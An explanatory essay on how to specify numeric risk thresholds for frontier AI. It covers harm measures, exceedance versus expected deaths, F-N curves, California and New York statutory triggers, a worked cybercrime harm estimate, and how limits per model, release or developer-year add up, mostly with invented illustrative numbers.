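# How to state a numeric AI risk threshold: units, reference periods and aggregation

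## What a complete numeric risk threshold has to say

A numeric AI risk threshold is a limit, written as a number, on how much harm an AI system may risk causing. Other dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation rules allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, and that the British nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable if it exceeds one in ten thousand per plant-year. Interest in similar limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, grew after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which they would deem severe risks from a model intolerable. A company could define its threshold by estimating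 risk, by measuring what a model can do, or in some other way.

In this literature, risk means the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk, stated in those two terms. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Ability is an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Developers still mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release but have no dependable way to estimate the chance that it leads to a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives this reason in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), explaining that AI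 has no record comparable to the accident data and well-understood kinds of failure that aviation regulators can draw on.

Capability thresholds are convenient, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that they mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. Safeguards then become hard to justify or calibrate, because they aren't tied to a particular harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the research group SaferAI, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that none expressed acceptable risk as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI specified severity, counting a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss,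 but left unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), still describes the field's threshold definitions as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based".

### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend that a company define risk thresholds first, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. A risk model connects the two by setting out the pathways from, say, a model's skill in biology to deaths or economic loss. The company uses it to find the level of skill at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and ordinary testing can show when a model has reached it.

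*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI paper, contains a fictional example of what a finished threshold might look like. In the example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must be protected at "security level 3", a grade on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. The rule is meant to keep the chance of a large economic loss under 1% per year. According to the paper, linking a test score to a yearly risk in this way is still difficult with current methods.

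Risk thresholds can also feed directly into a decision to release a model, but the 2024 recommendation is more cautious about this use and says they should inform the decision, not determine it. Crossing one might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more in-depth evaluations, but would not by itself settle whether to release the model. This is because the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, so assessors rely on modelling and expert judgement, and rare, very large events are difficult to estimate in any field. Koessler and colleagues would even allow a company to keep a capability threshold that fails to hold the estimated risk to an acceptable level, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

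A risk limit is useful even if a company can exceed it and carry on, mostly because it is set before the risk is estimated. Without a limit, a company has a strong incentive to argue, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A limit fixed beforehand takes that argument away. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company with a fixed limit is then tempted to underestimate the risk, and they suggest outside assessors and checks by regulators as remedies.

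If the wording of a limit allows several readings, a company may be tempted to wait for the risk estimate and then adopt a reading that the model passes. This is a problem whether the limit settles a decision or only informs it, because in both cases somebody has to be able to tell whether the model is over the limit.

### SaferAI's form, and what experts wanted

SaferAI calls a risk threshold a "risk tolerance". Campos and colleagues would prefer to state it as probability times severity per unit of time, and they illustrate this with a template: less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. The template is a good start because it includes a harm, a probability and a period, but it doesn't quite match their description. Probability times severity gives an expected harm, such as expected deaths per year. The template instead caps an exceedance probability, which is the chance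 that harm reaches a stated size. A developer can meet one kind of limit while breaking the other.

For harms whose severity is hard to quantify, the same paper accepts a fallback that gives the probability as a number and describes the harm in words. Its example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This threshold is weaker than it looks because "damage" could mean anything from one substation out for an afternoon to a national blackout lasting weeks, and people who disagree about what counts will disagree about whether the model passes.

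Even careful writers can get the wording of a threshold wrong. The Cybench rule, as printed, limits the risk of "causing economic damages below $500M", but the intended limit is presumably on damages above that amount. Drafters should check that the literal wording of a threshold matches what they mean.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence, now two years old, on how experts think thresholds should be set. Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's AI network, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement with the highest mean score was that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Respondents also wanted thresholds to come with a justification (1.42) and to account for uncertainty (1.38). They firmly rejected the idea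 that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and leaned against governments alone doing so (−0.42), but favored panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

The survey gives little guidance on how to choose the number. Respondents gave similar, lukewarm support to expert opinion (0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They did not favour basing it on the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). They did agree that different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage, need different risk thresholds (1.22).

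Respondents' views on how to use risk thresholds were close to the 2024 recommendation. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (mean 1.22), but averaged 0.00 on whether crossing one should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. Support for using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds was weaker (0.56), even though Koessler and colleagues put that use first. On the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, private-sector respondents averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. Private-sector respondents were only about a fifth of the sample, so the gap may not be precise, but it suggests that the people most likely to have to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds were the least convinced that they should.

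All of these figures call for caution because the questionnaire never asked outright whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have nudged people towards them. Some respondents may also have confused the terms, since OpenAI's policy used "risk thresholds" for what most researchers call capability thresholds. Support was modest for the statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least give ranges of numbers. It scored 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, the largest neutral share for any statement.

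### A first draft and its gaps

Suppose a developer decides to write a numeric threshold anyway. The developer is invented, and so are all the numbers in its policy and in the examples that follow. Its first draft reads:

> The risk of catastrophe from this model must stay below 0.1%.

The draft gives a probability but no severity, which is the opposite fault to that of OpenAI's definition. Because it contains a probability, it at first seems better than anything in the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a threshold must settle which harms and scenarios it covers, over what time, through what kind of causation and against what baseline before asking how much risk is acceptable. The draft sets an acceptable level of risk without settling these points first. In all, seven things are missing.

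- The harm. "Catastrophe" could mean a hundred deaths, a million deaths or a sum of money. It could cover only harm that flows directly from use of the model, or also a financial panic to which the model contributed at several removes.
- The exposure unit, which is what the limit is counted per: a model, a release, a developer or the whole industry. "This model" seems clear until the developer ships an updated version under the same name. Does the update get a fresh 0.1%?
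- The reference period, the span of time that the limit covers. A limit of 0.1% over the model's lifetime is strict. The same figure per day would allow a chance of about 31% in a year.
- The baseline. The 0.1% might cap the total risk of a catastrophe whatever its cause, or only the marginal risk, the amount that the model adds to a comparison world. That world might contain no modern AI at all, or it might already contain every competitor's model.
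- The condition. The draft might limit the chance that a catastrophe happens, or the chance that a misuse attempt succeeds given that someone tries. Say there is a one-in-twenty chance that anybody makes an attempt, and never more than one attempt, and that it would succeed 2% of the time. The overall chance is then 0.1%, right at the limit, while the chance given an attempt is twenty times the limit.
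- The estimate. Assessors are uncertain, so their answer is a spread of values. If the median is 0.05% and the 95th percentile is 2%, the model passes on the first figure and fails badly on the second.
- The share of a total. Biological and cyber risks might each get 0.1%, or they might have to split it. Other developers are adding their own risk at the same time. Campos and colleagues compare a risk tolerance to a budget that a developer can spend on different capabilities, and a budget needs a stated total.

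In the made-up figures above, the choice of condition changes the answer by a factor of 20 and the choice of estimate by a factor of 40. With nothing else changed, the two choices together make the strictest reading 800 times as strict as the most lenient. Whether the limit should be 0.1% or 0.2% matters little until the threshold specifies both.

### Two formulas for moving between units and periods

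Filling the gaps often means converting a limit from one unit or period to another, and two formulas do most of that work.

The first applies to repeated trials. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of causing the event, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For example, ten releases at 0.1% each give 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1.0%.

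When n times p is small, it is close to the result and can be used as a check. The approximation gets worse as n times p grows. For example, a thousand releases at 0.1% each give 63%, while multiplication would give 100%.

The second formula applies to time. It needs a hazard rate, written λ, which is the chance of an event per unit of time given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant over a time T, the chance of at least one event in that time is:

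1 − e^(−λT)

For example, a hazard rate of 0.1% per year over 30 years gives 1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3.0%.

This is the first formula with the trials made very short. If we divide the time T into n equal slices, each with a chance λT/n of the event, the chance that the event happens in none of them is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices shrink.

Both formulas rest on assumptions that AI can easily violate. Ten releases built on one underlying model, with the same safeguards, share their weaknesses, so they are not independent. If they would all fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one catastrophe across the ten stays at 0.1%, and the first formula overstates it about tenfold. A constant hazard rate is also doubtful when models become more capable each year. Replacing λT with the sum of the yearly rates corrects for this, so three years at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%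 give 1 − e^(−0.007), or about 0.7%.

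## Choosing the measure of harm: expected deaths or the chance of a disaster

The invented developer's draft limits the risk of "catastrophe", so the first fix is to define what harm counts. Picking a number of deaths isn't enough, because a model might lead to no deaths in a year, or ten, or a million, each with its own probability. A limit can only apply to some summary of these possibilities, such as expected deaths or the chance of a disaster, and different summaries can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

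Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm times its probability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of causing an event that kills 200 people and a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills 5,000. It has 2 + 5 = 7 expected deaths per year. Its exceedance probability for 1,000 deaths, the chance of an event that kills at least that many, is 0.1% per year. The smaller event doesn't affect that figure.

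### Two models with one expected death a year

In another invented example, Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people, and Model B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of causing one that kills 1,000,000. Neither poses any other risk. Both have one expected death per year, so they either both meet or both exceed any limit on expected deaths.

Now suppose the limit is on the exceedance probability, here the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people, and is set at 1 in 10,000 per year. Model A's probability is ten times this limit, and Model B's is one hundredth of it.

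Many people would think this result is backwards. A million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments, while a thousand separate accidents that each killed a thousand people might not. But under this limit, an event that kills a million people counts the same as one that kills a thousand. Changing the death toll at which the limit applies doesn't settle the matter. If the limit were 1 in 10 million on events that kill 100,000 or more, model A would pass, because it cannot cause such an event, and model B would fail.

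An exceedance limit also does not count events below its death threshold. Model C, another invented example, has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an event that kills 900 people. That is nine expected deaths per year, nine times as many as A or B, but C meets the 1,000-death limit because its probability of causing that many deaths is zero.

The argument for an exceedance limit is that some disasters are so bad that a society wants them to be very unlikely, whatever the average harm. An expected-harm limit suits harms that are frequent and mostly small, because the average then describes what will happen in a typical year. Expected deaths from two models can also be added together, even if the risks are linked.

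### Curves of frequency against deaths

Engineers who build dams and chemical plants have the same problem, and they often handle it by considering many sizes of accident at once. An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, usually with both axes logarithmic. For rare events the yearly frequency and the yearly probability are nearly equal, so every point on the curve is in effect an exceedance probability. Model A's curve is flat at 1 in 1,000 up to 1,000 deaths and then drops to zero. Model B's is flat at 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1,000,000 deaths.

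On linear axes, the area under the curve is also the expected number of deaths per year. This is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for model A and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 for model B.

A regulator can draw a limit line across the graph and require the whole curve to stay beneath it. The slope of the line reflects the regulator's attitude to large accidents. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the product of deaths and frequency is the same all along the line. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compiles safety limits from many industries, notes that a slope of −1 represents a constant yearly loss of life on the US Bureau of Reclamation's chart for dams. A steeper line shows aversion to large accidents, because it requires the deadlier accident to be more than ten times rarer. A flat line shows the opposite, and a single exceedance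 limit amounts to a flat line above its cut-off.

British and Dutch criteria for hazardous sites differ on this point. The British Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year, and analysts usually extend that point into a line with a slope of −1. Dutch policy long used a guide value of 0.001 divided by the square of N, which has a slope of −2. It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. Applied to models A and B, the lines give these results:

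| Limit line | Allowed at 1,000 deaths | Model A | Allowed at 1,000,000 deaths | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, from 1,000 deaths up | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times over | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times under |
| British point, slope −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times over | 1 in 100 million | 100 times over |
| Dutch guide value, slope −2 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 million times over | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 billion times over |

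These criteria apply to single sites, where a bad accident might kill hundreds, so the last column is not a proposal for AI. It illustrates the effect of the slope. The two models are equally bad at a slope of −1, but model B is a thousand times worse than model A at −2.

One argument against a steep line is that it may lead a regulator to spend money on preventing large accidents when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. The Dutch line allows 0.0001 expected deaths per year from accidents with 10 deaths but only 0.000001 from accidents with 1,000 deaths, so it gives a death in the larger accident a hundred times as much weight. Whether that is justified depends on how much worse a disaster is than the sum of its deaths. A plant explosion is perhaps not much worse, but the case for a steep line is much stronger for a pandemic that stops a country from functioning.

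A developer can set two or three pairs of likelihood and severity values instead of a whole line, which is enough to stop a model like B from passing unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold can consist of one such pair or several, and that several seem to be much more common.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

An F-N curve describes societal risk, the risk of harm to many people at once. Individual risk is the chance that one particular person dies, usually the person most exposed. The British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year applies to individual risk, and the regulator also calls a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 "broadly acceptable". American rules for rocket launches limit both kinds of risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the limits per launch as 1 in 10,000 for the public overall and 1 in 1,000,000 for the person most at risk.

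Individual limits exist mainly for fairness, because a factory could have a low total risk and still put nearly all of it on the family next door. Some rules give extra protection to especially vulnerable people. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for schools, hospitals and prisons.

For most catastrophic AI risks an individual limit does very little, because no small group faces much more risk than everyone else. An engineered pandemic or a collapse of the power grid endangers millions of people about equally. Spread over 8 billion people, model B's one expected death per year gives each person a risk of about 1 in 8 billion per year. That is 8,000 times below 1 in 1,000,000, the level that the British regulator calls broadly acceptable. If everyone on Earth faced a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, there would be 8,000 expected deaths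 per year. At the "unacceptable" level of 1 in 10,000, there would be 800,000. A developer who applies the nuclear industry's individual limit worldwide therefore sets a very lax threshold, even though the number looks strict. An individual limit makes more sense as an extra condition for a model whose harms would fall on a small group.

### What heavy tails do to an expected value

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an event falls slowly as the event gets larger. Very large events are then rare, but not rare enough to ignore in an average, so a few assumptions about them can determine the whole estimate of expected harm.

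Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model's yearly chance of an event that kills N or more people is 0.01 divided by the square root of N, for every N from 100 upwards. The chance is 1 in 1,000 for 100 deaths and about 1 in 3,200 for 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths depends on the largest event that the assessor thinks possible:

- If no event can kill more than 10,000 people, the model has about 1.9 expected deaths per year.
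- If the maximum is 1 million, it has about 20.
- If the maximum is the world's population, it has about 1,800.

The expected number of deaths has gone up nearly a thousandfold, while the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more hasn't changed. The size of this effect again depends on the slope of the F-N curve. If the curve falls more steeply than −1, small accidents contribute most of the expected deaths. Here the slope is only −½, so most of them come from the largest events, which assessors know least about.

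Heavy tails also make a clean record uninformative. Model B would most likely run for a century without killing anyone, so its observed average would be zero deaths per year, although its expected number is one.

I think extinction, if it is possible, ought to dominate the calculation as a matter of ethics, so it is reasonable for an expected value to depend on it. But that dependence makes a threshold hard to audit. Two honest assessors could agree on the probability of every disaster up to a million deaths and still reach expected values that differ a hundredfold, so they could disagree on whether the model passes. Exceedance limits avoid this problem because each one requires only the probability of exceeding a stated number of deaths. A developer who uses them should set one of those numbers high enough to cover the disasters that the expected value was meant to capture.

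### The triggers in Californian and New York law

Two American states already measure harm from frontier AI by the size of a single event. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a frontier developer's model materially contributes, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property damage or losses above USD 1 billion. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, also limits the kinds of incident that count. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The definition excludes information that people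 can find in similar form outside AI models.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same trigger. Bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate) replaces the act's original wording with a threshold of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than USD 1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident of the same listed kinds. A fall in the value of equity is not property damage under the bill, so a stock market drop after a cyberattack wouldn't count towards the billion. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

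Some older summaries give outdated figures, which can mislead anyone who copies them into a policy. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives the New York figure as 100 or more people, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives more than 100.

Both laws state the severity needed for an exceedance limit but no numeric likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" might mean a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it leaves any probability for them to set.

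### A yearly sum for cybercrime

An expected-harm calculation looks quite different in practice, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, showed by working one through for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, the expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The added harm from AI is this product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all kinds of attack.

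The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about USD 500 billion per year, with a 90% interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti based that estimate on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and on figures for security spending. It is far above the USD 16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues regard as a lower bound. They divided the USD 500 billion among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled scammers (tier 1) to state-level operators (tier 5).

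They then estimated what would change if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In tests on a simulated corporate network, the model had completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. For password phishing, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cause USD 10,000 of harm each, for a total of USD 80 billion. They assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the new ones succeed. That makes 1.92 million more successful attacks and USD 19.2 billion of added harm a year.

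Over all ten kinds of attack, the added harm comes to USD 67.9 billion per year. The last column below multiplies out the same inputs to give the number of successful attacks that AI adds:

| Attacker tier | Baseline harm per year (USD) | Added harm per year (USD) | Added successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: phishing, common malware | 120 billion | 26.4 billion | 2.28 million |
| 2: business email fraud, ransomware on small firms | 140 billion | 23.25 billion | 75,000 |
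| 3: ransomware and data theft at large firms | 150 billion | 18 billion | 4,500 |
| 4: unknown software flaws, supply-chain attacks | 60 billion | 0.24 billion | 1.6 |
| 5: critical infrastructure, national-scale attacks | 30 billion | 0.01 billion | 0.0026 |

About 73% of the added harm comes from tiers 1 and 2, where attacks cost USD 10,000 to USD 550,000 each. Anterola and colleagues compare the total with the USD 1 billion in SB 53, but they warn that their figure is a sum over a year, while the law's is a trigger for a single incident. They use the billion only as a rough reference and don't claim that any one AI-enabled attack would reach it.

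In the table, only tier 5 attacks cost more than USD 1 billion on average, and AI adds 0.0026 of them per year, or about one every 380 years. The same inputs therefore give USD 67.9 billion of added expected harm per year, but roughly a 0.3% yearly chance of an added billion-dollar incident. The 0.3% is itself unreliable because the table contains only average costs. The average successful supply-chain attack in tier 4 costs USD 500 million, and AI adds about 0.35 of them per year. If one in ten of those cost more than USD 1 billion, the yearly chance would be more than ten times as high. An expected-harm model can't give an exceedance probability unless it also includes how much the cost of individual attacks varies.

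Another mismatch with the law seems to me at least as important. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Much of the USD 67.9 billion would come from human criminals who use a model as a tool, and most of that would fall outside the statute however large the sum became.

Anterola and colleagues are open about the weakness of the inputs. Apart from the USD 500 billion, nearly all of them are the team's own rough judgements, and the division among attack types was chosen to add up to the total. The figure scales with the baseline, so the 90% interval alone puts it anywhere from USD 13.6 billion to USD 135.8 billion. Other assumptions push in different directions:

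- The calculation gives defenders no benefit from AI. If AI-assisted defence cancelled half of the added harm in tiers 1 and 2, the total would fall to USD 43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, about USD 18.25 billion would remain.
- The 60% success rate for tier 3 comes from the simulated network. A second method in the same paper, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. With that figure, tier 3 would add about USD 2.5 billion instead of USD 18 billion.
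- Only the new attempts get the success rates that AI makes possible. If existing attackers in tiers 1 to 3 reached the same rates, the paper's inputs would give another USD 96.5 billion or so.

Anterola and colleagues' only firm conclusion is that public access to such a model adds more than USD 1 billion of harm per year. This holds across the whole interval, but it is a weak test, because USD 1 billion is 0.2% of the baseline and any widely available tool that made cybercrime more than 0.2% worse would exceed it. The result also hardly depends on the dangerous capability that the 32-step test measures. In the calculation, a model that never completed the attack would still add USD 49.9 billion, nearly all of it from tiers 1 and 2. A yearly limit of USD 1 billion would therefore not distinguish a model with expert hacking skills from one that is merely good at writing phishing emails.

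The figure is more useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. The paper's central estimates are USD 135.8 billion per year if anyone can download the model, USD 67.9 billion with public access through the developer's servers, USD 39.3 billion if the developer also adds safety filters, and USD 0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use it. To get below USD 1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. These reductions are also guesses, but an auditor could test them. The capability threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model can reliably be shown to complete the full simulated attack, whatever the dollar total.

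### Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

The cyber total is measured in money. Its baseline covers direct losses, response costs and defence spending, but not deaths, such as those from an attack on a hospital. A developer who wanted one limit for all harms would have to convert between deaths and dollars.

The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay USD 100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay USD 10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation publishes an official value for its cost-benefit analyses. I'll use a round USD 10 million here.

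At that rate, USD 67.9 billion of cybercrime equals 6,790 deaths per year. Cutting the cyber figure by 1% would offset 68 expected deaths, or 68 models like B. The main trouble with a common scale is that a developer could stay within a single limit by blocking some phishing emails while its model became more helpful to someone building a weapon. The conversion also relies on willingness to pay for tiny changes in personal risk, which is a poor guide to how people value avoiding a million deaths at once. Willingness to pay also varies with income, so a death in a poor country may count for less. Nor does a rate of USD 10 million match SB 53. If the law's thresholds of 50 people and USD 1 billion are meant to be equally serious, they imply USD 20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

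Conversion helps a company or regulator compare harms with benefits or decide where to spend the next dollar on safety. I think its drawbacks outweigh these uses when setting a limit. The experts in the 2024 survey also agreed that different types of harm need different thresholds.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties. SB 53 already has a trigger for deaths and injuries, so they can compare a biological estimate with the law directly, and converting casualties to dollars would only add another number to dispute. They note that a dollar comparison is still possible. But they have no casualty total to convert, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of their frequency, success rate or death toll against experience. They also point out that the companies' biological thresholds address mass-casualty attacks, which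 are far larger than the law's trigger of 50 people. A limit written only for the largest attacks would miss many that the law already covers.

### The draft with a harm in it

The invented developer decides to limit exceedance probabilities at two sizes and to leave economic damage to a separate limit. Its second draft reads:

> The risk that this model materially contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people must stay below 0.1%. The risk that it materially contributes to one that kills or seriously injures more than 50,000 people must stay below 0.0001%.

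The definition of harm follows SB 53's wording, so the developer can use one definition for its policy and its legal duties, but it omits the law's list of qualifying conduct. The second size is a thousand times the first and its limit is a thousand times lower, which is a slope of −1. The developer didn't choose a steeper slope, partly because a probability of one in a million is already smaller than anyone can estimate with much confidence for an AI model.

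If the new draft's two limits are read as yearly, models A and B both narrowly fail, because each is exactly at one of them. Model C, which passed the 1,000-death limit, now fails by a factor of ten.

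## Choosing the unit and the period: per model, per release, per year or over a lifetime

The invented developer's second draft defines the harm, but it still limits the risk from "this model" and gives no period. Until the developer settles both points, nobody can work out the total risk the policy allows. A company that releases one model in ten years and a company that releases forty could both comply.

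### What aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight count

Aviation regulators use a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, which came from dividing a larger allowance among an airliner's many systems. The limit is an average over every airplane of a type, whichever airline flies it. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines this average as the number of times a failure is expected to occur over the operating lives of all those airplanes, divided by the total hours they will fly.

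Engineers usually divide the chance of the failure on a flight of average length by that length. Suppose a fault that matters only at landing has a 4 in a billion chance of occurring on each flight. On an airplane that makes two-hour trips, that is 2 in a billion per hour, which exceeds the limit. On one that makes eight-hour trips, it is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which meets the limit, although passengers face the same risk per trip on both airplanes. An hour is therefore a better unit for dangers that build up with time in the air than for dangers that come with each landing.

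Nuclear regulators often state risk limits per reactor-year. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that American operators must keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the French limit is 1 in 100,000. The unit suits reactors because a reactor is dangerous for as long as it runs, and an operator can't easily turn one reactor into two. The total risk still grows with the number of reactors, so a country with 100 of them, each exactly at the American limit, should expect core damage about once a century. The British limit on individual risk applies per plant-year, so if "plant" means a whole site, four reactors on one site have to share one limit.

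The US spaceflight safety rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, limits expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) per launch. For an orbital launch, the limit covers the period from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit, and a later reentry has a separate limit of the same size. A suborbital flight, which comes back down without reaching orbit, has one limit for the whole flight.

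These criteria don't limit total yearly risk, so an operator that launches 200 rockets a year may impose twenty times as much risk as one that launches ten. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a chapter from a space-safety textbook, compares risk per mission to the average number of people that an earthquake injures, and yearly risk to the number that lightning kills each year.

A good unit for AI would grow in proportion to people's exposure to the danger, so that doubling the activity doubles the number of units. Outsiders should be able to count the units, and a developer shouldn't be able to get a larger allowance by splitting one unit into several. Flight-hours, reactor-years and launches meet these tests fairly well, largely because airplanes, reactors and rockets are expensive physical objects. AI models are software, which is much easier to copy, rename and divide.

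### Five candidate units for AI

Consider one year at the invented developer, which has a 0.1% limit on the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. In January it releases a new model. In April it replaces the model with an improved version under the same name. In July it releases a smaller model under a new name. In October it lets the April version operate users' computers, without changing the model itself. The total risk that the limit allows depends on the unit:

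| 0.1% per | Units in the year | Allowed total | How to get a larger allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | 2 | 0.2% | Give an update a new name |
| Model version | 3 | 0.3% | Ship many small updates |
| Deployment decision | 4 | 0.4% | Release in stages |
| Developer-year | 1 | 0.1% | Move models into a subsidiary |

A limit per model name is the easiest to write but the easiest to abuse, because the developer chooses the names. It also doesn't account for how many people use the model or for how long.

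A version is easier to identify, because an auditor can check whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, have changed. But the October change didn't alter the weights, and it may have added more risk than the April update. A limit per version also allows as much risk for a repair as for a new product, so a developer that fixes its safeguards monthly would be allowed twelve times as much risk in a year as one that never fixes them.

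There is a better argument for setting the threshold per deployment decision. Koessler and colleagues expect that much of the risk could stem from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and those are the points at which someone can still refuse to go ahead. Stelling and colleagues look in safety policies for indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for a risk limit, and these must also be measurable by the developer before deployment. The weakness of this unit is that the developer decides what counts as one decision.

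A fifth candidate, the user or the query, tracks exposure to misuse better than the other four, but it works badly for catastrophes. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, a limit of 0.1% a year comes to about 1 in 365 trillion per query, which no developer could test directly. A developer could also lower its average by adding harmless traffic, much as longer flights lower the hourly figure for a landing fault, and extra queries cost far less than extra flight-hours. A per-query limit also allows more disasters as usage grows. Society may accept that for air crashes, because the benefits of flying grow too, but it is much harder to accept for pandemics.

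The best unit can also depend on how often the danger arises. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists limits from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard limits the chance of failure per use for equipment that has to act no more than once a year, and the chance of a dangerous failure per hour for equipment that acts more often. At the least demanding level, the limits are 1 in 10 per use and 1 in 100,000 per hour. These roughly agree for equipment that acts once a year, since 0.1 divided by the 8,760 hours in a year is about 1 in 88,000. A filter that blocks phishing requests works constantly and resembles the hourly case. A filter against bioweapon requests may rarely face a serious attempt, so its chance of failure per attempt is more useful to an assessor.

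Developer-years are easy to count, and a threshold per developer-year directly limits a developer's total risk, however many models it releases and whatever it calls them. A developer could still get around the limit by moving models into a subsidiary or licensing them to a partner. To prevent this, all use of a model could count towards the developer that trained it, just as the FAA's definition counts the hours of every airline towards one type of airplane.

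A limit per developer-year gives a start-up with a thousand users the same allowance as a company with a billion. That is a fair objection to using the unit to divide a total across the industry, but the unit can still suit a single company's policy. In practice, a yearly limit also doesn't determine which release to hold back. Before each release, the developer can estimate its total risk for the year with the new model included, and go ahead only if that total stays within the limit.

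### How repeated releases add up

Suppose the developer keeps its limit at 0.1% per release. With four releases a year, the total risk over the year can reach 1 − 0.999^4, or about 0.4%. With forty releases in ten years, it can reach 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. A developer could therefore meet its limit every time and still have roughly a 1 in 25 chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties over the decade.

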